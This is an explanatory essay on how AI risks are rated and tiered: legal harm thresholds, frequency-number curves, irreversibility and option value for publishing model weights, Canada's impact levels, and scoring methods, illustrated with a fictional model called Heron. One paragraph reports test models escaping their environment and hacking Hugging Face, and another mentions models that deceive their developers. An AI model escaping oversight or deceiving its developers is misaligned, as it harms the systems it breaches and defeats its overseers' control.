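Some guides to the New York law, such as Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act*, give an older threshold of 100 or more deaths or serious injuries. The governor signed the final version on 27 March 2026, and *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) notes that it brought some key definitions into line with California's. An earlier draft of California's SB 53 also had a higher threshold of more than 100 people, according to a California State Assembly analysis.

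Illinois followed in July 2026 with a similar law. WTOP News' *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (2026) gives the law's thresholds as 50 people or $1 million. The dollar figure is probably a misprint for $1 billion, since the article says the bill mirrors those of the other two states.

On the six-level scale, 51 deaths and $1 billion in damage would both be level 2, the same level as a plane crash. A low threshold makes sense for laws that mainly require companies to publish their safety plans and report incidents, because those duties burden companies much less than a ban would. But the definition puts 51 serious injuries and 5 million deaths in the same category. Companies that want to treat these differently have to write their own tiers, which both laws allow.

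Because the threshold applies to a single incident, it excludes harm that builds up gradually. The 500 yearly deaths from bad medical advice would not count, even though they are ten times the threshold, because they happen one at a time. Linked failures are harder to classify. If an escaped copy of Heron attacked 60 hospitals over a month and one patient died in each, a lawyer could argue that this was one incident or 60. Neither law's definitions settle the question.

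In July 2026, two models that OpenAI was testing escaped from their test environment and hacked Hugging Face. California said that the hack did not meet its threshold for reporting, according to *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). Three of the four kinds of incident that developers must report under the state's law, SB 53, involve harm that has already happened. The fourth involves a model that deceives its developer in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk.

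OpenAI, which had opposed SB 53, asked California in August to extend the law to models still in training or evaluation. The proposal would require developers to watch for conduct that could breach another organisation's security and expose its confidential information (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). This test has no minimum number of victims, so it would cover near misses, which are often the best warning of a larger accident. However, regulators might also have to read many reports of minor incidents.

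### How often against how many

A single threshold also doesn't show how much rarer a larger accident should be. Engineers who assess chemical plants and dams often use a frequency-number (F-N) curve for this. The horizontal axis shows a number of deaths, N, and the vertical axis shows how often accidents kill N or more people, both on logarithmic scales. The F-N curve is a version of Kaplan and Garrick's risk curve that measures damage in deaths.

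A regulator can draw a straight line on the same graph and reject any plant whose curve rises above it. If the regulator tolerates accidents with 10 or more deaths once in 1,000 years, the limit for other numbers is:

F(N) = 1/1,000 × (10 ÷ N)ᵃ

Here a is the steepness of the line, so a is 1 for a slope of −1 and 2 for a slope of −2.

| Deaths | Tolerated at a slope of −1 | Tolerated at a slope of −2 |
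|---|---|---|
| 10 or more | Once in 1,000 years | Once in 1,000 years |
| 100 or more | Once in 10,000 years | Once in 100,000 years |
| 1,000 or more | Once in 100,000 years | Once in 10 million years |
| 10,000 or more | Once in a million years | Once in a billion years |

At a slope of −1, an accident that kills a hundred times as many people has to be a hundred times rarer, so frequency multiplied by deaths stays at 0.01. At a slope of −2, it has to be 10,000 times rarer. Using the steeper line therefore means treating one accident with 1,000 deaths as a hundred times worse than 100 accidents with 10 deaths each, although the same number of people die.

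A slope of −2 is equivalent to setting α, the exponent that gives extra weight to large death tolls, at 2. A very large accident may deserve extra weight because it can overwhelm hospitals and leave nobody nearby to help. But Slovic and his colleagues found too little evidence for any formula based on deaths alone, and regulators have not agreed on one. British safety guidance has generally used a slope of −1, while Dutch guidance for hazardous plants has used −2.

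The choice of slope matters a great deal for shared models. With separate models, the 1,000 hospitals have an accident with 10 deaths about once in 1,000 years, which is on the limit for both slopes. If they share Heron, they have an accident with 10,000 deaths once in a million years, which is still on the limit at a slope of −1 but 1,000 times too frequent at −2.

The steeper line can also lead to more deaths. If better testing made Heron's fault ten times rarer, the shared model would cause a tenth as many deaths on average as the separate ones. It would still be 100 times over the limit at a slope of −2, so a regulator who applied that limit strictly would make the hospitals go back to separate models, and more people would die on average.

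The curve is mostly guesswork for the worst AI risks. At a slope of −2, the regulator would tolerate an accident with a million deaths once in 10 trillion years, which is about 700 times the age of the universe. No test could show that a model meets this limit. The limit effectively bans any model that could plausibly cause such an accident, and it would be more honest to write it as a ban.

### Many small harms against one grave harm

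F-N curves usually count only deaths, which avoids some hard comparisons. Most harm from a general-purpose model is likely to be much less grave. For example, a fault that wastes one minute for each of Heron's 500 million users wastes about 950 years in total. That is roughly 12 human lifetimes, but few people would consider it as bad as 12 deaths.

The philosopher T. M. Scanlon described a technician trapped in a television station during a World Cup match, who is receiving painful electric shocks. Rescuers can free him only by interrupting the broadcast. Scanlon thought they should do so at once, however many people are watching, because no single viewer's complaint compares with the technician's.

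The philosopher Alastair Norcross defends adding up small harms, pointing out that societies already trade lives for convenience. A lower motorway speed limit would save some lives, but many people think it reasonable to keep the higher one because it gets millions of drivers home a little sooner. The comparison with Scanlon's technician is imperfect, since the drivers share both the risk and the benefit, while the technician gains nothing from the match.

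A series of gradual steps also makes it hard to defend refusing to add up small harms. Many people would agree that 100 people each losing a leg is worse than one death, and that 10,000 people each losing a foot is worse than 100 losing a leg. If the series continues down to headaches, with the harm slightly less grave and the number of people a hundred times larger at each step, accepting every step means accepting that an enormous number of headaches is worse than one death. Anyone who rejects that conclusion has to reject one of the steps, and it is difficult to say which.

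A compromise is to add up harms only when they are similarly serious. The Alan Turing Institute's 2021 formula has roughly this effect, because the number of people affected can add no more than 2 points. A minor harm to more than a million people has a severity of 3, below the 4.5 for a single death, but a critical harm to that many people has a severity of 5.

The six-level scale has no such cap. A fault that costs 10 million people $1 each does $10 million in damage, which puts it at level 1, the same as a death. The compromise seems better suited to tiers. The number of people affected would matter mainly when ranking harms of similar gravity, and a very large number could raise a harm by one level but not by three. This doesn't solve the problem of gradual steps, because someone still has to decide which harms are close enough to compare.

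Assessors should also distinguish a small harm from a small chance of a grave one. If the medical chatbot gives each of its 500 million users a one-in-a-million chance of death, it will cause about 500 deaths, which is serious whether or not small harms can be added together. Even a one-minute delay may be fatal for someone trying to call an ambulance.

### Heads or shares

Suppose a translation fault in Heron causes 1,500 people to miss a flood warning. They might be scattered across a country of 60 million or belong to a language community of 2,000. The number of people affected is the same, but in the second case it is three-quarters of the community.

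The share matters partly because people usually rely on relatives and neighbours after a disaster, and in the small community most of them would need help too. The loss might also close the community's only school or end the use of its language. Article 7 of the AI Act includes both kinds of measure. When the Commission considers adding a use to the high-risk list, it must take into account whether the harm could affect many people or disproportionately affect a particular group.

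If severity depended only on the share of a group that was harmed, a fault that harmed nine members of a ten-person chess club would rank above one that harmed a million people in a country of 60 million. Assessors could also change the rating by redrawing the group, because almost any set of victims makes up a large share of some group. And it would be hard to explain to a victim from a large community why their injury counted for less.

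It is better to report both the number of people affected and the share of each group affected, using groups the assessor has chosen in advance. Reporting by group would also make some faults easier to find. The 1,500 people are only 0.0025% of the country's population, so a test of average performance would probably miss the problem, but a separate test in their language would reveal it.

Vulnerability belongs under gravity rather than group size. If an assessor has already rated a harm as graver because the welfare claimant has no savings, they shouldn't also count that claimant as more than one person.

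### Harm without a headcount

Some of the most serious harms are to institutions such as courts and elections. Counting everyone who depends on the institution does not help much in comparing the severity of these harms, because the number is nearly always the whole population. In a country of 60 million, a forged video of one judge and a year-long closure of every court would both be counted as affecting 60 million people.

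Counting only the people directly harmed distinguishes risks more usefully. If the courts closed, assessors could count the defendants who stayed in jail without trial and the tenants who could not challenge an eviction. But this count would miss people whom courts protect without their ever going to one. For example, an employer may pay wages on time because staff could sue.

Wisakanto and colleagues describe institutional harm in words instead. On their scale, large protests that significantly disrupt the economy are level 1, riots and violence in several cities are level 2, and martial law is level 3. A breakdown of government in dozens of countries is level 5. Their scale for international relations runs from small trade sanctions to nuclear war.

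Assessors using these descriptions don't have to invent a number of victims, but the descriptions still imply a comparison with deaths, because martial law is in the same column as 700 deaths and $7 billion in damage. Someone might place martial law much higher after living under it for ten years, or lower after a single quiet week of it.

The state laws don't cover most harm of this kind. If an AI agent disabled an election authority's computers, injured nobody and caused $100 million in damage, the incident would be far below the $1 billion threshold, even if the country had to hold its election again.

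A regulator could measure such harm by which functions stop, over how large an area and for how long. For courts, the lowest level might be one courthouse closed for a week, and the highest might be no working courts anywhere in the country for a year. Assessors could check these facts without assigning justice a monetary value, but they would still have to decide what number of deaths belongs in the same tier as each level of closure.

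## Why does it matter whether a harm can be reversed?

A court that closes for a year can reopen, but a tenant who lost their home in the meantime may never get it back. Whether the harm was reversible depends on whether an assessor looks at the court or at the tenant. People use the word "irreversible" in at least three senses:

- Nobody can restore the earlier state of the world. An extinct species stays extinct.
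- Nobody can make the victim whole, even with generous compensation. Money does not make up for losing a child.
- Nobody can take back the decision. A government can repeal a tax, but it can't make a published secret unknown again.

A single event can be irreversible in one sense and reversible in another.

| Event | Can anyone restore the earlier state? | Can compensation make up for it? | Can anyone take back the decision? |
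|---|---|---|---|
| An agency's AI tool wrongly delays a payment by two days | Yes, almost entirely | Yes | Yes |
| An AI agent deletes a shop's only copy of its sales records | No | Mostly, if the money covers the lost work and sales | Yes, the shop can stop using the agent |
| A chatbot's medical advice kills a user | No | No | Yes, the company can withdraw the chatbot |
| A developer lets anyone download its model, and nobody misuses it | There is no harm to undo | There is nobody to compensate | No |

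Withdrawing the chatbot protects future users but cannot undo the death of the user who died. The developer in the last row has harmed nobody so far, but it has given up most of its ability to respond if somebody misuses the model later.

The United Nations guide's test of remedy concerns the outcome for the victim. OpenAI's criterion of "irremediable" harm and the Code of Practice's reference to changes that are hard to reverse also concern outcomes, while the economic argument for caution is mainly about decisions.

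### Why a developer can't recall published weights

A model's weights are its parameters, which the developer can keep on its own computers or publish for anyone to download.

Suppose the developer of Heron, the fictional general-purpose model, publishes its weights on Monday and discovers on Friday that Heron can help people make a pathogen. The developer can delete its own copy and ask hosting sites to do the same, but it can't recall the copies people have already saved. If it had offered Heron only as an online service, it could have switched the model off the same day.

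The danger may shrink or grow over time, even though the decision is permanent. Vaccines may improve until Heron's help is of little use to an attacker. But the danger may also grow, because a large model needs expensive hardware that few people have at first, and more people will be able to run it as computing gets cheaper.

Some benefits of publishing weights exist because nobody can take the weights back. A researcher can repeat an experiment on exactly the same model five years later, and a hospital doesn't have to worry that the developer will withdraw a model it relies on.

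### The value of waiting to learn more

Economists showed in the 1970s that keeping an option open has value. In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, Arrow and Fisher (1974) considered whether to develop a natural area when nobody knows how much people will value it in future. Planners who preserve a valley can still build a dam there later, but if they flood it and then find that people wanted the valley, they can't get it back. Arrow and Fisher showed that planners who expect to learn more about the area's value should be more reluctant to develop it than planners who ignore that prospect. The economist Claude Henry published a similar result in the same year.

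Economists call this extra value of preservation "quasi-option value". The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries that publishes economic policy guidance, defines it as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment. It exists only if the commitment is irreversible and the decision-maker is uncertain but has a chance to learn more.

Heron's developer faces the same problem with a new model. It thinks there is an 80% chance the model is safe and a 20% chance it is dangerous, and it will learn which is true after one period. Publishing the weights now brings a benefit of 10 in the first period. After that, it brings a further 40 if the model is safe or a loss of 100 if it is dangerous. These figures are in arbitrary units and include everyone's gains and losses, including the public's.

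Publish now: 10 + (0.8 × 40) − (0.2 × 100) = 22

Wait, then publish only if safe: (0.8 × 40) + (0.2 × 0) = 32

Offer a service, and withdraw it if dangerous: 10 + (0.8 × 40) + (0.2 × 0) = 42

Never publishing is worth 0. A developer who compared only publishing now with never publishing would publish, since 22 is more than 0, and would miss two better plans. Waiting gives up the early benefit of 10 but avoids an expected loss of 20. The service avoids the same loss and keeps the early benefit.

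The mistake was to leave two plans off the list. This calculation uses ordinary expected value throughout. It gives no extra weight to permanent harm and doesn't assume that the developer dislikes risk, so someone who defends expected harm as the measure can accept it.

If p is the chance that the model is dangerous, publishing now is worth 50 − 140p and waiting is worth 40 − 40p. Waiting is better than publishing now when p is above 10%, but publishing now is better than never publishing until p reaches about 36%. Between those two figures, a yes-or-no assessment that compares only publishing now with never publishing would mistakenly approve a release that the developer should delay.

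### What the developer has to learn, and how fast

Waiting is only useful if the developer learns something from it. If the developer learned nothing in the first period and published anyway, the result would be (0.8 × 40) − (0.2 × 100) = 12, which is worse than publishing at once. The quasi-option value is the difference between the results of waiting with and without learning, or 32 − 12 = 20.

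Business economists use a slightly different measure. In the theory of investment that Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck set out in 1994, the value of the option is how much better off a firm is when it can postpone a decision than when it must decide today. For Heron's developer that is 32 − 22 = 10. *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* (Fisher, 1997) examines how the two measures are related. Both support waiting here, but a reader who sees only "option value" in a report can't tell which one the analyst calculated.

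The example also assumes that testing always reveals whether a model is dangerous, but real tests miss some dangers. If the tests caught only 30% of dangerous models, waiting would be worth 32 − (0.2 × 0.7 × 100) = 18, and publishing now would be better. With these numbers, waiting is better only if the tests catch more than half of dangerous models.

The service is worth 42 only if the developer always withdraws a dangerous model before the harm occurs. If it were too late in a quarter of those cases, the service would be worth 42 − (0.2 × 0.25 × 100) = 37. If it were too late in more than half of them, waiting would be better. A service can also become irreversible without the developer intending it, if a thief copies the weights or an attacker saves a dangerous answer before the developer switches the model off.

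A service may bring smaller benefits than published weights, since outsiders can't modify the model freely. But the developer can still publish the weights once it knows they are safe, so it loses only part of the first period's benefit. If the service brought 5 instead of 10 in that period, the plan would still be worth 37.

Most developers also have choices between full release and none, such as publishing a smaller version of the model or giving the full version to a few hundred vetted researchers. Hanemann (1989), in *Information and the concept of option value*, found that some conclusions about option value need modifying when development can happen at many levels instead of being all or nothing. Limited release may also be better than waiting because some faults appear only when many people use a model, so a developer that keeps it in the laboratory may learn very little.

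### Sunstein's two principles

In *Irreversible and Catastrophic*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2006) turns the economics into two principles for regulators. Under the Irreversible Harm Precautionary Principle, regulators who don't know how large or likely an irreversible harm is should pay for an "option" to prevent it later. Under the Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle, they should take special precautions against the worst outcomes.

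The two principles are separate because irreversible and catastrophic harms only partly overlap. Losing a family photograph is irreversible but not catastrophic, while a month-long national power cut would be catastrophic even though engineers could eventually restore the supply.

Thinking of the ability to withdraw a model as an option to buy is useful because it prompts the developer to ask how much that option is worth paying for. In the Heron example, it is worth at most 10, since the service yields 42 and the next-best plan, waiting, yields 32. If monitoring and running the service cost 6 more than publishing, the service would yield 36 and still be the best plan. If they cost 12 more, it would yield 30, and the developer should wait instead.

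Sunstein (2006), in *The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle*, gives three reasons for special precautions against catastrophe. People sometimes fail to appreciate the expected value of catastrophic losses. Politicians may delay a precaution without good reason when its costs are immediate and its benefits come much later. Some dangers have probabilities that nobody can estimate, which makes an ordinary calculation unreliable.

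All three reasons for special caution apply to AI to some extent, but they support different remedies. If people underestimate catastrophic losses, calculating those losses more accurately may be enough. If politicians or companies put off precautions, someone has to set the rules in advance. The lack of reliable probabilities is the strongest reason for special caution about an AI-assisted pandemic, but a much weaker one for a chatbot's errors in routine medical advice.

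### Every choice closes some options

In *Irreversibility* (2010), Sunstein also identifies a serious difficulty with irreversibility as a criterion, which is that any loss is irreversible in a sense, because time only runs forwards. Suppose Heron would have helped doctors to diagnose a rare disease. If its developer waits a year, a patient who dies of it during the delay has suffered a harm as permanent as any that the model might have caused.

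Precautions can also be irreversible. The OECD makes this point about equipment that has only one use. The usual example is a fishing fleet. A government that spends €500 million on specialised laboratories for testing AI models can't recover most of the money if the tests turn out to be useless. Keeping options open can therefore be a reason to delay a regulation as well as a model.

A rule against irreversible choices would therefore forbid both releasing the model and holding it back. Sunstein (2002), in *The Paralyzing Principle*, makes this objection to strong versions of the precautionary principle, which would require regulation whenever there is a possible risk. He considers the weakest versions sensible, such as the 1992 Rio Declaration, in which governments agreed that scientific uncertainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against "serious or irreversible damage".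 But the "or" means that even a trivial loss would qualify if it were permanent, and only the condition that measures be cost-effective keeps governments from spending heavily to prevent it.

The objection is a good reason not to treat irreversibility as a veto, but irreversibility can still be weighed with other considerations. The example above includes the permanent loss from delay, which is the early benefit of 10. Waiting is better because it avoids a larger expected loss of 20. If the early benefit were 25, perhaps because using the model would save many patients in its first year, publishing now would be worth 37 and waiting would be worth 32. The developer should then publish rather than wait, although offering the service would be better still, at 57.

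An assessor should therefore ask how large the loss would be, how long it would last and whether anyone could still avoid it later with reasonable effort or expense. A year without a better photo-sorting tool is a permanent loss, but it is tiny next to the enormous and equally permanent loss of life in a pandemic. Whether Heron's developer can avoid a pandemic by waiting also depends on the marginal risk, which is small if a rival is about to publish an equally dangerous model.

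Sunstein also describes a separate sense of irreversibility, in which a loss is unique because nothing can replace what is lost. This sense doesn't depend on learning. Suppose everyone knows that a policy will end the use of a small community's language. Nobody would learn anything by waiting, so the quasi-option value is zero, but the loss would still be grave and no payment would make up for it.

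An assessor has to include that kind of loss in the size of the harm, without adding a separate penalty for permanence. In the Heron example, this loss would raise the figure of 100. The ability to withdraw the model instead affects whether the harm happens at all.

### Canada's four levels

Canada's federal government uses reversibility to help set tiers for its own AI. Departments must complete an assessment before they use an automated system to make or support an administrative decision, such as whether someone qualifies for a benefit. The assessment places the system at one of four impact levels.

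The April 2023 version of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* has the best-known description of the levels. Decisions at the lowest level often have impacts that are "reversible and brief", and those at the highest have impacts that are "irreversible and perpetual". The table lists those descriptions and the main duties alongside the score bands in the current questionnaire.

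| Level and score | Typical impacts | Outside review | Who makes the final decision | Who must approve the system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I: 0–25% | Reversible and brief | None | The system may decide alone | No special approval |
| II: 26–50% | Likely reversible and short-term | At least one expert | The system may decide alone | No special approval |
| III: 51–75% | Difficult to reverse and ongoing | At least one expert | A human | The department's deputy head |
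| IV: 76–100% | Irreversible and perpetual | At least two experts | A human | The Treasury Board, a committee of ministers |

The government amended the directive on 24 June 2025, according to the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Progress on AI in government*. A consultation draft, the Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024), kept the duties in the table but added approval by an assistant deputy minister at Levels I and II. It also proposed giving people a detailed explanation when they are refused a benefit or service at Level II or above. None of the four levels bans a system outright.

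The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* page now gives reversibility less prominence in its description of impact levels. An earlier edition distinguished the levels by the reversibility and expected duration of the impact. The current edition, dated 28 May 2026, labels them by the size of the impact, from "little to no impact" to "very high impact". Reversibility and duration still affect the level, as do the system's context and data.

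### How the score sets the level

In the current edition of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, a department answers 65 questions about risk, worth up to 169 points in total. Questions about data account for up to 55 points, impact for 52, the project for 22, the system for 17, the algorithm for 15 and the type of decision for 8. The department's total as a percentage of the maximum determines the level.

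Two of the impact questions in the Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* (2025) are about permanence. The first is whether the impacts are reversible, likely reversible, difficult to reverse or irreversible. The second is how long they could last, with answers from brief to perpetual. It makes sense to separate the two because a department may leave an easily corrected mistake in place for years.

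The wording of the first question also matters because it covers the impacts of a decision, not whether an official can withdraw it. A minister might cancel a deportation order, but if the person has already been deported and killed, the impact is irreversible. The tool's guidance is less careful and refers to the "reversibility and duration of the decision", which might lead a hurried official to give the wrong answer.

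Permanence has a limited effect on the score. A department that gave the most serious answer to every impact question but scored nothing elsewhere would get 52 of 169 points, or 31%, which is only Level II. A system that scored nothing for its data but the maximum in every other area would still reach only 67%, or Level III. A system can therefore do permanent harm without coming near the level whose typical impacts are "irreversible and perpetual".

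Safeguards can also lower the level. The department answers 41 further questions about consultation and protective measures, worth up to 77 points. If it gets at least 80% of them, it may deduct 15% from its risk score. Suppose a tool for ranking benefit claims scores 94 points for risk:

Without the deduction: 94 ÷ 169 ≈ 56%, Level III

With the deduction: (94 × 0.85) ÷ 169 ≈ 47%, Level II

A human must make the final decision at Level III, but the system may make it alone at Level II. The deduction for safeguards is the same whether they make a permanent harm less likely or only improve the paperwork, so a department could lose the human check on an irreversible decision by keeping good records and consulting widely.

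The tool's rule for unknown answers is harder to defend. Officials who don't know the answer to a question must choose the option with the lowest score, so if they don't know whether a system's effects are permanent, the assessment treats them as reversible. Arrow and Fisher's argument counts against this rule, because keeping an option open is valuable precisely when nobody yet knows how bad the outcome could be.

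## How can these criteria be combined with probability?

In Canada's questionnaire, irreversibility is one of many factors that add points to a score. Other ways of combining gravity, number affected and irreversibility with probability can rank the same risks quite differently.

Suppose the developer of Heron, the fictional general-purpose model from earlier sections, rates three risks from 1 (lowest) to 4 (highest) on each criterion.

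| Risk | Gravity | Number affected | Irreversibility | Likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biased ranking of job applicants | 2 | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| Leak of users' intimate data | 3 | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| Help with a mass-casualty attack | 4 | 4 | 4 | 1 |

The biased ranking would affect many applicants, but most of them would eventually find other work. The leak would harm fewer people, but more seriously, and it could not be undone. The attack would be by far the worst outcome, but the developer thinks it is unlikely.

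Here is how five methods rank the three risks. The last one also uses estimates of yearly probability.

| Method | Job ranking | Leak | Attack | Order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood × average severity | 10.7 | 9 | 4 | Job ranking, leak, attack |
| Gravity + number affected + likelihood | 10 | 8 | 9 | Job ranking, attack, leak |
| Severity first | 2.7 | 3 | 4 | Attack, leak, job ranking |
| Gate, then likelihood × average severity | 10.7 | 9 | Top tier | Attack, job ranking, leak |
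| Probability ceiling for each severity class | 9 times over | 25 times over | 10 times over | Leak, attack, job ranking |

The five methods rank the three risks in five of the six possible orders, so the choice of method can decide the result. Because the ratings are invented, this doesn't show how often the methods disagree in practice. If one risk had the highest rating on every criterion, all five would put it first. *Normative Challenges of Risk Regulation of Artificial Intelligence and Automated Decision-Making* (2022) counts the aggregation of risks among the critical value choices in the EU's proposed AI Act, and notes that the proposal spread these choices among different actors.

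### Multiplying likelihood by average severity

The first method treats the three severity criteria as equally important, averages them and multiplies the result by likelihood:

Job ranking: 4 × (2 + 4 + 2) ÷ 3 ≈ 10.7

Leak: 3 × (3 + 2 + 4) ÷ 3 = 9

Attack: 1 × (4 + 4 + 4) ÷ 3 = 4

Multiplying a severity rating by a likelihood rating resembles calculating expected harm, but the ratings don't measure actual quantities. The calculation treats an event with a likelihood rating of 4 as four times as probable as one rated 1, when the real difference may be a hundredfold.

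A low likelihood can offset even the highest severity. The attack has the highest rating on all three severity criteria but scores only 4. If Heron regularly greeted a handful of users by the wrong name, that fault would rate 1 for gravity, number affected and irreversibility and 4 for likelihood, so it would also score 4. A manager who looked only at the scores would think the two were equally urgent.

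Averaging the severity criteria has a similar effect. If Heron reveals a dissident's identity to a government that tortures its opponents, the harm rates 4 for gravity, 1 for number affected and 4 for irreversibility. The average is 3, the same as for the leak, because only one person suffers. Under the United Nations guide, by contrast, a harm can be severe on one criterion alone.

The method also counts permanence twice if staff give the leak a higher rating for gravity because its effects last.

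Even the instruction to multiply is ambiguous. If the developer multiplied all four ratings together, the job ranking would score 64, the leak 72 and the attack 64, which would put the leak first.

The method is most useful for a long list of routine faults, none of which could be disastrous. A support team with 200 bug reports needs a rough order of work, and a mistake in the order does little harm.

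### Adding the ratings

The second method adds gravity, number affected and likelihood. The Alan Turing Institute's formula for human-rights risks, by Leslie and colleagues, is similar but gives the number affected half as much weight, which would make the totals 8, 7 and 7.

As with that formula, adding the scores makes most sense when the scales are logarithmic. If each step is a tenfold increase, the job ranking, at 10 points, would be about ten times as bad on average as the attack, at 9.

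The result depends on the steps being equal. Suppose each step in gravity represents a hundredfold increase, while each step in number affected or likelihood is still tenfold. Gravity should then count double:

Job ranking: (2 × 2) + 4 + 4 = 12

Leak: (2 × 3) + 2 + 3 = 11

Attack: (2 × 4) + 4 + 1 = 13

The attack now comes first, although no rating has changed.

A low likelihood can still offset high gravity, but it can lower the score by at most 3 points, while gravity and number affected can together raise it by up to 6. An attack that rates 4 for both therefore scores at least 9, and the fault with users' names scores at most 6. For rare disasters, this is a clear improvement on multiplying by an average.

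The sum leaves out irreversibility, so the leak comes last even though it has the highest irreversibility rating. This avoids double counting if the gravity scale already includes irreversibility. If it doesn't, irreversibility should be added to the sum, and the totals would be 12 for the job ranking, 12 for the leak and 13 for the attack.

This method suits a regulator or company that has to compare many risks of very different sizes and has defined its scales carefully. It is a poor choice if staff have chosen labels such as "serious" and "critical" without deciding how much worse one is than the other.

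### Severity first

The third method ranks risks by severity and uses likelihood only to break ties. On average severity, the attack comes first with 4, the leak is second with 3 and the job ranking comes last with 2.7.

This is close to the UN's approach to human-rights harms. *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (Gasiola, Cen and Zufall, 2026) argues that the Act also implies a severity-first approach. The paper points out that the word "combination" in the Act's definition of risk is ambiguous and can lead to different outcomes.

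A difference in severity always outweighs a difference in likelihood, so the attack would stay at the top of the list even if its probability fell to one in a trillion.

Small differences in severity also matter too much. If staff raised the job ranking's gravity from 2 to 3, its average would equal the leak's. The developer would then use likelihood to break the tie, which would put the job ranking second. One disputed rating can therefore determine whether the developer considers likelihood. Broad severity groups reduce this problem because more risks tie, so the developer uses likelihood to order more of them.

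"Severity first" also requires the developer to define severity. Averaging lets a low rating for gravity offset a high one for number affected. If the developer instead judged each risk by its highest rating on any severity criterion, as the UN guide's rule might suggest, all three would tie at 4. Ordering them by likelihood would then put the job ranking first, the leak second and the attack last, the reverse of the order in the table.

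The method works best for deciding what to investigate first when the list of risks is short and nobody can estimate their probabilities well. It gives little guidance on how much effort each risk needs, because the top risk may take an hour's work or a year's.

### A gate for the worst harms

A gate is a condition that puts a risk in the top tier whatever its other ratings. In this example, any risk rated 4 for both gravity and irreversibility meets this condition. The developer ranks the rest by likelihood times average severity, so the attack comes first, followed by the job ranking and the leak.

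Under this approach, a low likelihood can offset any harm except the worst ones. This is a reasonable compromise if a few outcomes call for strong safeguards however improbable they seem, and ordinary trade-offs are acceptable for everything else. It fits the unacceptable-without-safeguards tier well because that tier also sets a fixed response for a small group of risks.

The conditions need to be set carefully. Every death is grave and permanent, so this gate would admit a one-in-a-billion chance that Heron's medical advice kills a single user. Most hospital software and most cars would also qualify. If the top tier requires months of testing, the developer would soon have no time left to address the attack.

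One solution is to require a rating of at least 3 for number affected as well. That would exclude the single death from bad advice, but also the tortured dissident. A developer who accepts the UN's view of rights might prefer a second gate for gross abuses such as torture, with no minimum number of victims. Another solution is to require a minimum probability, although someone would then have to estimate it for the events with the least evidence.

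If the gravity scale already includes permanence, the gate's two conditions are really one. This makes the gate look stricter than it is, but it doesn't inflate a score because the gate doesn't add anything up.

The leak falls one point short of the gate, which gives staff a reason to rate its gravity as 3 rather than 4. Gasiola and colleagues call the wider problem "risk hacking". They warn that if providers choose how to quantify risk, or how to apply the method to fundamental rights, they may place their systems in too low a category and escape some of the rules.

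A gate based on severity also can't show when safeguards are good enough. Filters and account checks make the attack less likely but no less severe, so it would stay in the top tier however well they worked. To decide whether to release Heron, the developer needs a separate test of the residual risk.

### A probability ceiling for each severity class

Civil aviation has such a test. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates aircraft in the United States, puts each possible failure of an aircraft's systems into one of five classes and gives most of the classes a maximum probability. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), a guide for manufacturers, gives these approximate limits:

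| Class | Typical effect | Highest acceptable probability per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| No safety effect | Inconvenience to passengers | No limit |
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew | 1 in 1,000 |
| Major | Physical distress, possibly injuries | 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injuries to a few people other than the flight crew | 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic | Two or more deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft | 1 in a billion |

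Each step up in severity after "minor" makes the limit a hundred times stricter. This spacing, like the slope of a frequency-number line, sets how quickly the limit tightens as harm increases.

The figure of one in a billion goes back to Concorde. According to the guide, British regulators in the 1960s reasoned roughly as follows:

1. A severe accident happened about once in a million flight hours.
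2. About 10% of those accidents came from faults in the design of the aircraft's systems, which is one in 10 million hours.
3. An aircraft had at most about 100 possible system failures that would be catastrophic. Sharing the one in 10 million equally among them gives each failure one in a billion.

The ceiling therefore applies to each type of failure, not to the whole aircraft. Suppose 1,000 aircraft of the same type each fly 3,000 hours a year. One type of failure at the ceiling would happen about once in 333 years across the fleet, but with 100 such types of failure, one would happen about every three years. The FAA stresses that its figures are not targets for the accident rate.

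The developer can apply the same idea to Heron. Suppose it sets the class by gravity alone and allows a yearly probability of 10% for a gravity of 2, 1% for a gravity of 3 and 0.1% for a gravity of 4. Staff estimate the probability of each risk without safeguards, then divide it by the ceiling:

Job ranking: 90% ÷ 10% = 9 times over

Leak: 25% ÷ 1% = 25 times over

Attack: 1% ÷ 0.1% = 10 times over

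These results are more useful than a score of 10.7 or 9 because each shows how much safeguards must reduce the probability of the harm. They also show that all three risks are too high, which a ranking can't show. If safeguards cut the chance of an attack to 0.05%, that would be half the ceiling, provided the safeguards kept working.

The spacing of the ceilings still determines which risk comes first. With aviation's hundredfold steps, the ceilings would be 10%, 0.1% and 0.001%. The job ranking would still be at 9 times its ceiling, but the leak would be at 250 times its ceiling and the attack at 1,000 times. Even the protected Heron, at 0.05%, would be at 50 times the ceiling for an attack.

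A low probability can therefore make up for high severity, but only at a rate that someone has chosen in advance. The FAA also prevents a mild effect from cancelling out a serious one by listing several effects for each severity class and joining them with "or". A failure that could kill a few passengers is therefore at least hazardous, even if the crew could cope with it easily. Heron's developer has no such rule and uses gravity alone, so a ranking fault that harms 500 applicants has the same ceiling as one that harms 5 million. Including number affected and irreversibility would correct this without counting anything twice, as long as the gravity scale left both out.

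### What aviation adds to the numbers

In addition to the probability ceilings, the FAA requires that no single failure cause a catastrophe, regardless of its calculated probability, except in very unusual conditions. Manufacturers must assume that any one part can fail on any flight, and must usually provide a backup. A calculated probability below one in a billion is also not enough if experience suggests that the failure can happen.

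A similar rule for Heron would forbid the developer from relying on one filter to prevent an attack. If the filter failed, account checks or a second filter would have to stop the attacker. The developer could follow this rule without knowing the probability of an attack, which makes it easier to apply than the 0.1% ceiling.

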